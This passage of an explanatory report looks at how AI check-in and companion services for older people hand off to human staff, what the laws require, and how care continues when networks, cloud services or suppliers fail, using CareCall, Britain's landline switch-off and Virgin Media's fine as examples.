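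If the institution allows only five hours for flagged calls, ten people a week will get no follow-up. Their alerts will still appear on the screen, and the institution can still say that staff monitor every call, but those people will not have reached human help. Staff could reduce the backlog by making the software flag fewer calls, but they would then miss more real problems. Care homes face the same trade-off with bed sensors.

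The Seoul pilot had far more staff than this. The city hired 14 part-time workers to monitor 301 people. The workers Jo and colleagues interviewed worked 16 hours a week and looked after 20 to 28 people each, which allowed 34 to 48 minutes a week per person. Staff at the invented institution spend under six minutes. Seoul's workers had time to listen to recordings and learn who spent most of the day in bed, and they gave those people more attention. A city that buys the same software but provides a tenth of the staff time is unlikely to get the same service.

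In Seoul, CareCall mainly added calls that staff would probably never have made. Most participants already got check-up calls from public officials, and these continued during the pilot. Staff still felt that CareCall lightened their work. One, who monitored 26 people, thought a human call could easily last 30 minutes. At that length, calling all 26 twice a week would have taken 26 hours, ten more than she worked.

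Figures from NAVER (2026) support this reading. Researchers at Yonsei University surveyed institutions that use CareCall and put its social value at 14.4 billion won. Time saved on telephone outreach accounts for 15.5 million won of that, or about 0.1%. At the hourly wage the researchers used, this is roughly 870 hours across all the responding institutions, less than half a year of full-time work. The figure is net of any extra time institutions reported spending on calls. Automatic delivery of official notices saved over eight times as much.

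More than three-quarters of the 14.4 billion won credited to CareCall comes from suicides and solitary deaths it supposedly prevented. The researchers multiplied the number of risks that institutions said it had detected by the social cost of a death, and attributed the whole amount to CareCall. This treats every detected risk as a life saved, although staff say many of the remarks counted as risks are figures of speech. The widely reported 44.2% reduction in solitary deaths was a reduction in their rate of increase, based on comparing only two provinces with CareCall and two without.

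Kang and colleagues studied 80 people with dementia, whose median depression score improved from 8.5 to 6.0 out of 15 over 31 weeks of calls. The study had no comparison group, and some of the researchers worked for NAVER. None of these studies measured how long a flagged person waited for a human, but an institution could calculate this from its own records.

### Which design practices have evidence behind them

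Designers and researchers suggest several ways to improve handoffs or reduce the need for them. Services already use most of these methods, but that doesn't show that the methods help.

| Practice | Use or testing so far | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken request for a person | Tested with 100 older people, no control group | Three false activations and no real emergency |
| Daily button, with a call if missed | Small feasibility trial with older people | Workable enough to study; effect on emergencies unknown |
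| Saying that it is a machine | In use and required by some laws | Effect on older people's reliance untested |
| Prompting contact with friends and family | In use | Not tested separately |
| Detecting heavy dependence | Tested on transcripts, mostly from younger adults | Software recognised most of the behaviours |
| Starting with a human befriender | Recommended only | Untested |
| Choosing who receives alerts | In use | Not tested separately |

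A button or phrase for reaching a person should work at any moment, including mid-conversation. The Seoul user who asked to talk to someone shows that a fixed phrase isn't enough, because people ask in their own words. The software has to treat "is there anyone who could help me?" as a request for a person. An older person may also need a button for days when she can't find words.

A service can say plainly that the caller is a machine without spoiling the call. Some CareCall users preferred the calls because they came from a machine. One said that when depressed, it was hard to refuse a friend who called and suggested dinner, but easy to refuse a machine. Disclosure doesn't prevent attachment. The Korea Herald's *Can AI robots replace family?* describes four older people who all called their companion robots "human" or "family". One, Jin Deok-soon, could not bear to give hers back after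 a three-month trial.

Older people also need to know what the machine can't do. CareCall once offered to send bags of rice to someone who was short of money, and during development it kept suggesting a trip to karaoke or a hike. A promise to "let someone know" would be more dangerous, because the person might wait instead of ringing for help. Developers could let the chatbot make that promise only in fixed wording, and only after a named worker has accepted the alert. The wording could include who will ring and by when, and what number to dial if the person gets worse. Nobody seems to have tested this suggestion.

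Several services, including CareCall, encourage people to socialise more, but this does little for someone like Jin, who says she doesn't really have friends. Calling someone for the user would be more useful. CareCall can't do this, so its developers trained it not to offer to ring a user's daughter. The Pyeongchang speaker could connect people to relatives or health centre staff on request.

Software can already recognise some signs of heavy dependence. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 114 conversations between adults and the companion apps Character.AI and Replika. They listed 14 behaviours that may indicate emotional over-reliance, and openly available language models recognised 12 of them satisfactorily. At least one behaviour appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, but visible harm in only 10.5%. If software raised an alert at the first sign,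 at most one alert in six would concern a conversation with visible harm. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend responding to patterns that recur and build up, and responding more strongly as they do.

The study did not test any response. The people whose conversations it used were about 33 on average, and an older person who talks to a companion on most evenings may simply spend more evenings alone. Ordinary contact can also reveal dependence. Kim Choong-ki, a man in his sixties, felt "so empty" during the month his companion doll was away for repair. The worker who collects a broken device could ask how its user will manage without it and arrange a few calls.

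If each person started with a human befriender, the machine would have someone to hand them over to. A volunteer who has visited a woman for a month knows how she normally sounds, and may be the person she would choose to hear from on a bad day. Services already do small parts of this. Health centre staff in Pyeongchang visited every home to set up the speaker, and the Seoul staff surveyed people's health before the calls began. Visiting 200 people once for an hour each would take 200 hours, about as much time as ten weeks of follow-up in the invented institution.

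Consent should cover who gets an alert and about what. In the daily button trial, each person named a contact at the start. CareCall asks users or their legal guardians to agree to data collection, and they can withdraw at any time. But a consent form alone isn't enough. Jo, Kim and colleagues report in *Incorporating Multi-Stakeholder Perspectives in Evaluating and Auditing of Health Chatbots* that after CareCall began to remember earlier conversations, people told it more about their health, but some grew uneasy when its questions became very specific. They also point out that people who delete their history might delete the information that would have brought help.

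Korean welfare officials and social workers told Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2024, *The Experience of Social Workers in Big Data–Based Care Services*) that privacy worries made it harder to find people at high risk and get them to accept the services. A woman who hides problems from her son might speak more freely if she could choose to have the service tell the nurse about missed tablets and her son only about emergencies. After a few months, once she has seen what the service passes on, staff should ask her again what she wants shared.

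### What New York and California require

New York's law on AI companions, Article 47 of its General Business Law, took effect in November 2025. It covers systems that remember earlier sessions, ask unprompted questions about feelings and keep up a personal conversation. Operators must tell users at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, that they are not communicating with a human, and repeat this at least every three hours if the interaction continues. They must make reasonable efforts to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and refer the user to a crisis service such as the 988 line. The state's attorney general enforces the law.

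California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires chatbot operators to have and publish a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including a crisis referral. From July 2027 operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. They must disclose that the chatbot is an AI only where a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue.

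These laws only partly fit eldercare. ElliQ, the companion robot that New York's ageing office gives away, probably meets that state's definition. A check-in call with a fixed list of questions about food and pills probably doesn't, and a bed sensor certainly doesn't. The three-hour reminder suits someone who spends a whole evening on an app. An older woman who has a five-minute chat six times a day may hear the notice once, in the morning, and if she has dementia, she may have forgotten it by the second chat.

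A crisis referral is also only part of a handoff. When the software detects a worrying remark, it sends a message to the person in trouble, who has to act on it. There may be nobody else who knows about it or checks whether she called. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that crisis lines reduce the immediate risk for people who call them, but that few people use them when they are offered out of context. The paper's own survey covered 53 people who had turned to AI in a mental health crisis, none of them over 65. Some did so because they feared burdening other people, and a phone number does little to ease that fear.

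Neither law requires a crisis-line referral for a fall or a missed tablet, and it would be the wrong kind of help. A woman on the kitchen floor needs somebody to come and lift her, and a man who has missed two days of heart tablets needs a nurse or pharmacist who can see his prescription. If the woman tells her AI companion that she has fallen, it could answer kindly and do nothing else without breaking either law's crisis rules. A neighbour who says the stairs have left her ready to die, when she is only tired, may get a suicide line's number.

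California's annual count will include how many referrals operators issued, but not whether anyone got help. An ageing office that buys companions could use its contract to require the supplier to name who receives alerts about falls, illness and missed medication, and at what hours. It could also require monthly reports of how many alerts a person acknowledged and how long each older person waited.

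## How care continues when the AI, the network or the supplier fails

A handoff works only if the alert can leave the house. A power cut, a broken router, a supplier's bankruptcy or a phone company closing an old line can stop it. A fallback is a way to get the same help when the AI, or something it runs on, fails. The best-documented failure happened in Britain and did not involve AI. Because people who wore emergency pendants had not answered its messages, the phone and broadband company Virgin Media cut off the lines the pendants needed. AI services usually depend on more links than those pendants did.

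### What has to work before help comes

Suppose an older man falls in his living room and shouts to a smart speaker for help. The speaker needs mains power, and a router and a broadband line to carry his words to a cloud service. That service uses another company's language model to work out what he meant, then alerts a monitoring centre, where someone has to be on duty. If any of these six links fails, nobody comes. The figures in the table are invented.

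| Link | How it might fail | Share of the time down | Hours down a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mains power | A storm brings down a cable | 0.02% | 2 |
| Router | Someone unplugs it to vacuum | 0.2% | 18 |
| Broadband | A digger cuts the line | 0.5% | 44 |
| Cloud service | A faulty update spreads | 0.1% | 9 |
| Model supplier | Too many requests arrive at once | 0.5% | 44 |
| Monitoring centre | Its phone system crashes | 0.05% | 4 |

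The man can't get help for about 120 hours, or five days, a year, even though no single link is down for more than 44 hours. An engineer calculates this by multiplying the share of time each link works: 0.9998 × 0.998 × 0.995 × 0.999 × 0.995 × 0.9995, or about 0.986. Every extra link lowers the result, even a very reliable one. A supplier that promises 99.9% availability is probably describing only its own link, so a buyer has to ask about the others.

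The cheapest improvement is often to remove systems that a call for help depends on. If a button by the man's chair calls the monitoring centre directly, the call needs neither the cloud service nor the model, and his time without help falls to about 67 hours. A designer who wants the AI to interpret each call can still send the alert first and add the interpretation when it arrives.

### Two routes that fail together

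The home could also have a second route to the monitoring centre, such as a mobile connection that takes over when the broadband fails. Broadband is down 0.5% of the time, or 44 hours a year, and suppose mobile is down 2% of the time. If the failures are independent, mobile will be down for 2% of those 44 hours. The home would then lose both routes for about 53 minutes a year, so even a backup less reliable than broadband removes nearly all the lost time.

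But suppose half of the broadband failures also take out mobile, because a storm cuts the power to both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, where one event disables both the main system and its backup. Both routes would then be down together for 22 hours a year, plus about 26 minutes when separate faults overlap. If the man paid for a mobile network with half as many faults of its own, he would cut that time by 13 minutes a year. Backup power that kept both routes working through the storm could prevent most of the 22 hours.

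Those hours would probably come in one or two long stretches, in bad weather, when the house is dark and cold and a fall is more likely. An annual average doesn't show this. Someone who falls during a half-hour outage can nearly always get help soon afterwards, even if there are outages like that on 44 days of the year, but someone who falls during a single 22-hour outage may lie on the floor all night.

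The assumption that half the failures are shared is invented, but mobile masts do lose power along with the homes around them. About 20% of British mast sites have backup power for at least an hour and 5% for at least six hours, according to a report on the findings of the regulator, Ofcom, by ISPreview, a British telecoms news site. In a power cut of up to about an hour, roughly two-thirds of the population could still make an emergency call, partly because emergency calls can use any network. Ofcom's *Mobile RAN power resilience*, the source of these figures, cites an earlier rough estimate that an hour of backup for all four mobile networks would cost between £0.9 billion and £1.8 billion.

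An hour of battery life is also often too short. Dumfries and Galloway Council, which covers a rural part of Scotland, told Ofcom that 35% of the power cuts in official data for 2022/23 lasted more than an hour.

### Britain replaces its old phone lines

About 1.8 million people in the UK use telecare, according to ISPreview's *Openreach pilot emergency UK phone lines for 2027 analogue switch off* (2026). Traditional pendant alarms call the monitoring centre over the landline. The copper phone network supplied its own power, so an ordinary landline kept working during a power cut. Digital calls go through a broadband router, which needs mains power, and some older alarms don't work properly on digital lines.

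The phone companies had good reason to announce in 2017 that they would retire the analogue network. Manufacturers no longer make its parts, so engineers now repair it with pieces from sections already out of use. The UK government's *Moving landlines to digital technologies* reports more than 2,600 major incidents on the network in 2024/25, or about seven a day. A telecare user who stays on it therefore also faces a growing risk that her alarm will fail.

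Two years after the announcement, the telecoms regulator Ofcom proposed that, in a trial of the change in Salisbury, no phone company should move a customer with telecare unless a suitable replacement was in place. Virgin Media objected in *Ofcom’s consultation on Promoting competition and investment in fibre networks* (2019) that a phone company can't know everything its customers plug into their lines, and that one person who refused to replace an outdated alarm could hold up a whole area. It also argued that migration "should not be prevented by the inaction of a single customer" when vulnerable customers didn't respond at all. It preferred more information, engineer visits and work with local agencies.

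Virgin Media could not identify every alarm user, as it said, but it also disconnected customers it knew had alarms. Ofcom (2025) found that between August 2022 and December 2023 the company cut off telecare customers who did not engage with the migration, though it was aware of the risk. Their alarms could not reach a monitoring centre while they were disconnected. The company also failed to identify and record other telecare customers properly, so they missed the extra support they were due. Ofcom concluded that the disconnections put thousands of vulnerable people at direct risk of harm.

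Virgin Media reported several serious incidents to Ofcom in November and December 2023 and paused its migrations. In December 2025, Ofcom fined it £23.8 million for breaking the company's own policies on vulnerable customers. The fine would have been £34 million without a 30% discount for admitting liability and settling. According to the BBC's *Virgin Media fined £24m for leaving vulnerable customers 'at risk of harm'*, neither Ofcom nor the company has given the exact number of people affected or how long they were at risk.

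Ofcom based the penalty on potential harm. Earlier reports that two vulnerable Virgin Media phone customers had died had added to the concern, according to ISPreview's *Virgin Media UK Fined £23.8m Over Poorly Handled Digital Phone Migrations* (2025). Ofcom made no finding on whether the company broke the separate rule on uninterrupted access to emergency services because it gave priority to the rules on vulnerable customers, according to its *Investigation into Virgin Media’s compliance with rules relating to vulnerable consumers* (2023).

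Virgin Media told ISPreview that most migrations had gone smoothly. Customers heard about the change at least three months ahead, and those it knew to use telecare got extra support from six months ahead. It repeatedly contacted people who did not respond, by post, email, phone and text, and sometimes by knocking on the door. Where necessary, it supplied batteries that lasted eight hours. This was a serious effort by the standards of ordinary customer service, but some people still lost their alarms because of how the company had decided to treat customers who did not respond.

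### When the customer does not answer

A woman who ignores five letters about her phone line may be in hospital or have dementia. She may think the letters are a scam, leave the post for a daughter who visits once a month, or see no reason to act when her phone still works. In any of these cases she may still need her alarm, and in some she is more likely to need it. A vulnerable user's failure to reply must therefore never count as consent to disconnect, and should prompt someone to visit her.

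Virgin Media's remedies go some way towards this. It reviewed customer records by hand, contacted 42,991 telecare customers to support them, and committed to keeping those who don't respond in a "continuous loop of engagement" instead of disconnecting them. It is also working with local councils on what to do about customers who still haven't responded when it shuts the old network. Virgin Media, BT and others signed the UK government's *Public Switched Telephone Network charter*, under which nobody moves a telecare user to a digital line until the customer, the phone company or the telecare company confirms that the alarm works.

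Later rules weaken that promise for people who don't answer. Under the UK government's *Communication Providers Final Engagement Protocol* (2026), a phone company may end a telecare user's service if she hasn't responded to three attempts to reach her through at least two channels. The company then sends a final letter with at least 60 days' notice and makes at least three calls to her and any contact she has named. It also alerts the telecare provider or council at least ten working days before the service ends, if it knows which one and can legally do so. The company asks the provider or council to confirm that it has the alert and has tried to reach her, but the protocol doesn't require the company to wait for an answer, so she can lose her line even if nobody has read the alert.

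The protocol's defenders are right that a decaying network has to close eventually and that no company can keep it running for one person who won't open the door. But the company can help keep her safe without her reply by having someone visit, see whether she has an alarm and test it. If she refuses a new line, the council or telecare provider can offer her an alarm that uses a mobile network, where there is a signal. If 1% of the 1.4 million lines still on the old network belong to telecare users who haven't replied, which is a guess, visiting all 14,000 would take about 95 people eight weeks, at two hours per visit including travel. Openreach, the BT subsidiary that maintains most of the network, says it has trained 4,000 engineers to support telecare users.

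Companies can also find alarm users without waiting for them to write back. The UK government's *Telecoms Modernisation* (2026) asks them to check whether a line has called an alarm monitoring centre. Openreach (2025) reported that its engineers moved more than a thousand telecare customers to digital lines in a pilot, after which it offered the service nationwide.

BT tried a different way to get a reply from a small group of people who had ignored letters, emails, texts and calls for two years. It warned them that it would pause their broadband, then did so if necessary, leaving their landlines on. More than 80% got in touch, many of them after the warning alone. BT calls this a controlled trial but gives no figure for a comparison group, and it plans to do the same with every customer who has not responded. The method keeps emergency calls working, which Virgin Media's did not. It could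 still harm someone whose fall sensor or check-in device runs over Wi-Fi, and it doesn't reach people without broadband. Somebody will probably have to visit the people who still don't reply.

In February 2026 Ofcom raised concerns about BT's ordinary procedures too, saying that staff could wrongly record whether a customer had telecare and that restoring a failed alarm line could take too long. Jackson (2026) reports in *Ofcom secure BT changes to protect vulnerable UK users during digital phone* that Ofcom closed the case in September after BT added system alerts, training and post-migration checks, with the last changes due by the end of November.

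Telecare suppliers were also slow to adapt to the digital landline switchover. The consumer organisation Which? checked seven large suppliers in August 2025. Fletcher, in *Major telecare providers putting vulnerable customers at risk during digital landline switchover*, reports that three still sold alarms that worked only on an analogue line, and that one of the three listed two such alarms as digital until Which? pointed out the error.

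When an AI service changes its terms, requires an update or stops supporting an old device, the supplier has to decide whether to cut off people who don't respond. If an 86-year-old with memory loss must tap "accept" for her check-in calls to continue, the supplier should keep the calls going until a person has spoken to her or to someone she has chosen.

### Eight weeks before the switch-off

Openreach will switch off the analogue network on 31 January 2027. The original date was December 2025, but concern about people with alarms delayed it. The telecoms minister, Ian Murray, told the phone companies in a letter that 1.4 million of 35.2 million lines still had to move, according to UA.News' *UK minister urges operators to protect vulnerable subscribers*. Virgin Media O2 and KCOM will close their own analogue networks later in 2027. Telecompaper's *UK telecoms minister calls on operators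 to ensure safe PSTN shutdown* (2026) reports that Murray wants assurances that the companies will finish the work safely.

The deadline will not be extended, according to TechRadar's *Openreach* (2026), but Openreach has prepared a temporary voice-only service for lines that miss it. That is a sensible fallback for emergency calls, though it may not carry the signals of every alarm. In November, NOW, a broadband company that offers only the old technology, was telling customers that their phone, calls to 999 and any telecare on the line would stop working if they did nothing.

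The biggest remaining dispute is over power cuts. Ofcom's 2018 guidance asks phone companies to give customers a way to call the emergency services for at least an hour when the power fails at home. This service should be free for people who depend on their landline, according to ISPreview's *New guidelines on accessing emergency services via broadband VoIP* (2018). The companies have since promised batteries that last longer than an hour, but they have not committed to a number of hours.

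Rural politicians say this isn't enough. IBTimes UK's *Rural Residents Fear Landline Switchover Could Cut Off Emergency Calls* quotes Torcuil Crichton, who represents the Western Isles, calling the batteries "simply not adequate" because power cuts there often take out phone, internet and mobile signal together. Markus Campbell-Savours described an older person alone in a Lake District valley when the router loses power overnight, the battery runs flat and the nearest mast then fails. This is the same common-cause failure as in the invented example. In such a valley, it could be too optimistic to assume that only half of broadband failures also take out mobile service.

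The Digital Poverty Alliance's *DPA backs calls to delay digital landline switchover to 2030* (2026) calls for backup batteries for everyone over 60 and an end to forced switches to digital landlines in homes with no indoor mobile signal. A delay would let those homes keep landlines that work without household power for longer, but the lines would keep deteriorating. Longer-lasting batteries in homes and at mobile masts would protect people whenever the switch happens, and a delay might be justified only where nobody can install them in time.

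### When records and cloud services go down

A failure at a software company can affect hundreds of care providers in one morning, whereas telecare alarms fail one house at a time. In August 2022, criminals attacked Advanced, a British company, with ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays. Advanced's products included Caresys, which care homes use to manage their work, and Staffplan, which schedules home-care visits. Some health services lost access to their records for weeks. In 2025 the UK's data protection regulator fined the company £3.07 million after finding that the attackers had taken data on 79,404 people, including instructions for getting into the homes of 890 who received care there. Fallback plans also have to protect these instructions, because burglars could use them.

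The best numbers on deaths from outages come from American hospitals. Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay, health policy researchers at the University of Minnesota, used Medicare records to compare hospitals hit by ransomware with others. In the first week of an attack, the affected hospitals treated 17% to 25% fewer patients. Among patients already in hospital when the attack began, about four in 100 died, compared with an expected three. The researchers estimated that attacks between 2016 and 2021 killed 42 to 67 Medicare patients. Each day of an outage probably does less harm in care homes, where residents need fewer urgent tests than hospital patients, but the outage may last longer because many homes have no technical staff.

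Ordinary downtime also leads to mistakes. Ethan Larsen and colleagues searched American hospitals' patient-safety reports in 2018 and found 76 that involved a records system being down. Nearly half concerned laboratory samples and results, and about one in seven concerned medication. In 46% of the reports, staff had no downtime procedure or had not followed it. Hospital staff don't report every incident, so the count is a poor guide to how common the problem is, but a care home still has good reason to check whether its staff know its downtime procedure.

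Cloud failures can stop AI services and simpler devices at the same time. On 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon's data centres in Virginia disrupted thousands of services for about 15 hours, and many people's Alexa speakers and Ring doorbells stopped responding. A month later, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of websites, cut many users off from ChatGPT and Claude for several hours. A care agency that used one as a backup for the other could have lost both, even though competing companies run them. Nobody seems to have counted the reminders that older people missed on either day.

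### When the supplier leaves

When a supplier closes or drops a product, the loss is permanent, unlike an outage. In 2021 Amazon launched Alexa Together, a subscription that let relatives see whether an older person was using her speaker and let her call an emergency line by voice. Amazon ended the service in 2024 although it was in no financial trouble, so a supplier's size is a poor guarantee that a service will last. The speakers still played music, but families who relied on the subscription had to arrange something else.

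Owners lose more when the whole device depends on the company. Embodied sold a talking robot called Moxie for $799 to help children practise social skills. In December 2024 it told customers that an expected investment had fallen through and it was closing. Moxie relied on cloud servers for conversation, so the robots would stop working, and the company said it could not offer refunds. Embodied later released software that let owners run the robot from a home computer, which helped technically able parents.

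Few people of 85 who live alone could do that. If the company that makes her AI companion closed, an older person might lose her medication reminders, her blood pressure log and the check-in that alerts her family, as well as facing the distress of losing the companion. An agency that gives out hundreds of companions, as New York's ageing office does, needs to know in advance who would visit those people and what would replace each function.

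### A plan for working without the system

A care provider's plan should set out how staff will do each job that the system now does. There is almost no direct evidence from eldercare, so this advice rests mostly on arithmetic, the British telecare case and hospital reports.

Staff need paper copies of what they can't safely guess: each resident's medicines, doses and allergies, the contact list, and any instructions that matter at night. These must be printed before a failure, because the printer needs power too. If a thirty-bed home prints its medication charts every 12 hours and the system fails 11 hours after a printout, nobody can tell from the paper which doses residents have had since. A second dose of a blood thinner could be as dangerous as a missed one. Printing after every medicine round uses more paper but removes most of that uncertainty. Home-care agencies also need the day's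 visits on paper, with the door codes in a locked place. Paper copies are the best-supported part of the plan, because the hospital reports include medication errors during downtime.

The backup call path must not depend on the same equipment as the main one. If the router's mobile backup and the staff mobile use the same mast, one power cut can disable both. The manager should ask each supplier which network its device uses and how long the battery lasts, then unplug the router and press a pendant to check that the call arrives. Devices should also send the monitoring centre a signal every few minutes, so that staff notice when one stops working. In a valley with one mast, the only independent path may be a neighbour who agrees to knock during a power cut. Ofcom's figures on masts support the need for a separate path, but they can't show which arrangement works best for older people.

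When night sensors fail, carers have to check on residents in person. In a home with thirty residents, looking into every room takes about an hour at two minutes each, and rounds every two hours take four hours of a nine-hour night. A home that removed its second night carer when it bought sensors has one person left to do the rounds and answer calls, so its plan needs to name someone who is paid to come in. Some carers may also never have learned to notice changes in a resident without the system.

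Check-in services have a bigger shortfall. If an agency's AI calls 200 people every morning, staff would need about 33 hours to ring them all at ten minutes each. The agency should decide in advance whom to ring first. If 30 of them will see nobody else that day, two workers can ring those 30 in two and a half hours, and the rest can wait until the afternoon or the next day. The list needs updating every week, since a person becomes a higher priority when, for example, their daughter goes on holiday. Calls and rounds like these are ordinary care work, but no study has measured how quickly staff can resume them after a year's break.

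A stop rule defines when staff can stop relying on the system without asking permission. The home could decide that if one bed sensor sends no signal for 15 minutes, staff check that resident in person, and if three sensors stop sending signals at once, they start rounds for everyone. A system can also keep running but make mistakes, for example if an update makes the AI leave chest pain out of its call summaries. After each update, the agency could run ten recorded calls with known problems through the software. If it misses any of the problems, staff read the transcripts themselves until the supplier has fixed the fault and the software passes the test again. These numbers are guesses, and a provider should adjust them after a few months.

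A home can test these arrangements with drills. Every two months, the manager could tell night staff that the screen is off for an hour while a colleague keeps watching it in another room. Staff would do a round, find three residents' last doses on paper and ring the on-call person. In a home with twelve night carers who work in pairs, six drills a year can include everyone once, while quarterly drills would miss at least four people. The hospital reports suggest that a written procedure is not enough, since staff did not always follow it, but no trial has tested how much drills help in a care home.

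A care provider should agree exit terms before it signs the contract, because it will have little bargaining power once it depends on the system. If it takes four months to hire and train a night carer, the supplier should have to give at least four months' notice before ending the service. The supplier should also have to name the companies whose cloud and models it uses, and help staff contact every user in person. The contract should forbid the supplier from cutting anyone off for not replying to its messages.

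A notice period gives little protection if the supplier goes bankrupt, as Embodied's customers found when the company ran out of money. The provider therefore needs safeguards that don't depend on the supplier staying in business: a monthly copy of its records in a format other software can read, ownership of the phone numbers that residents call, and devices whose emergency button works without the supplier's servers. It could also hold back part of the fee until the supplier has handed everything over, or set aside enough money to pay for a few months of extra staff. A small agency may not be able to negotiate these terms alone, but a council or state that buys for thousands of people probably can.
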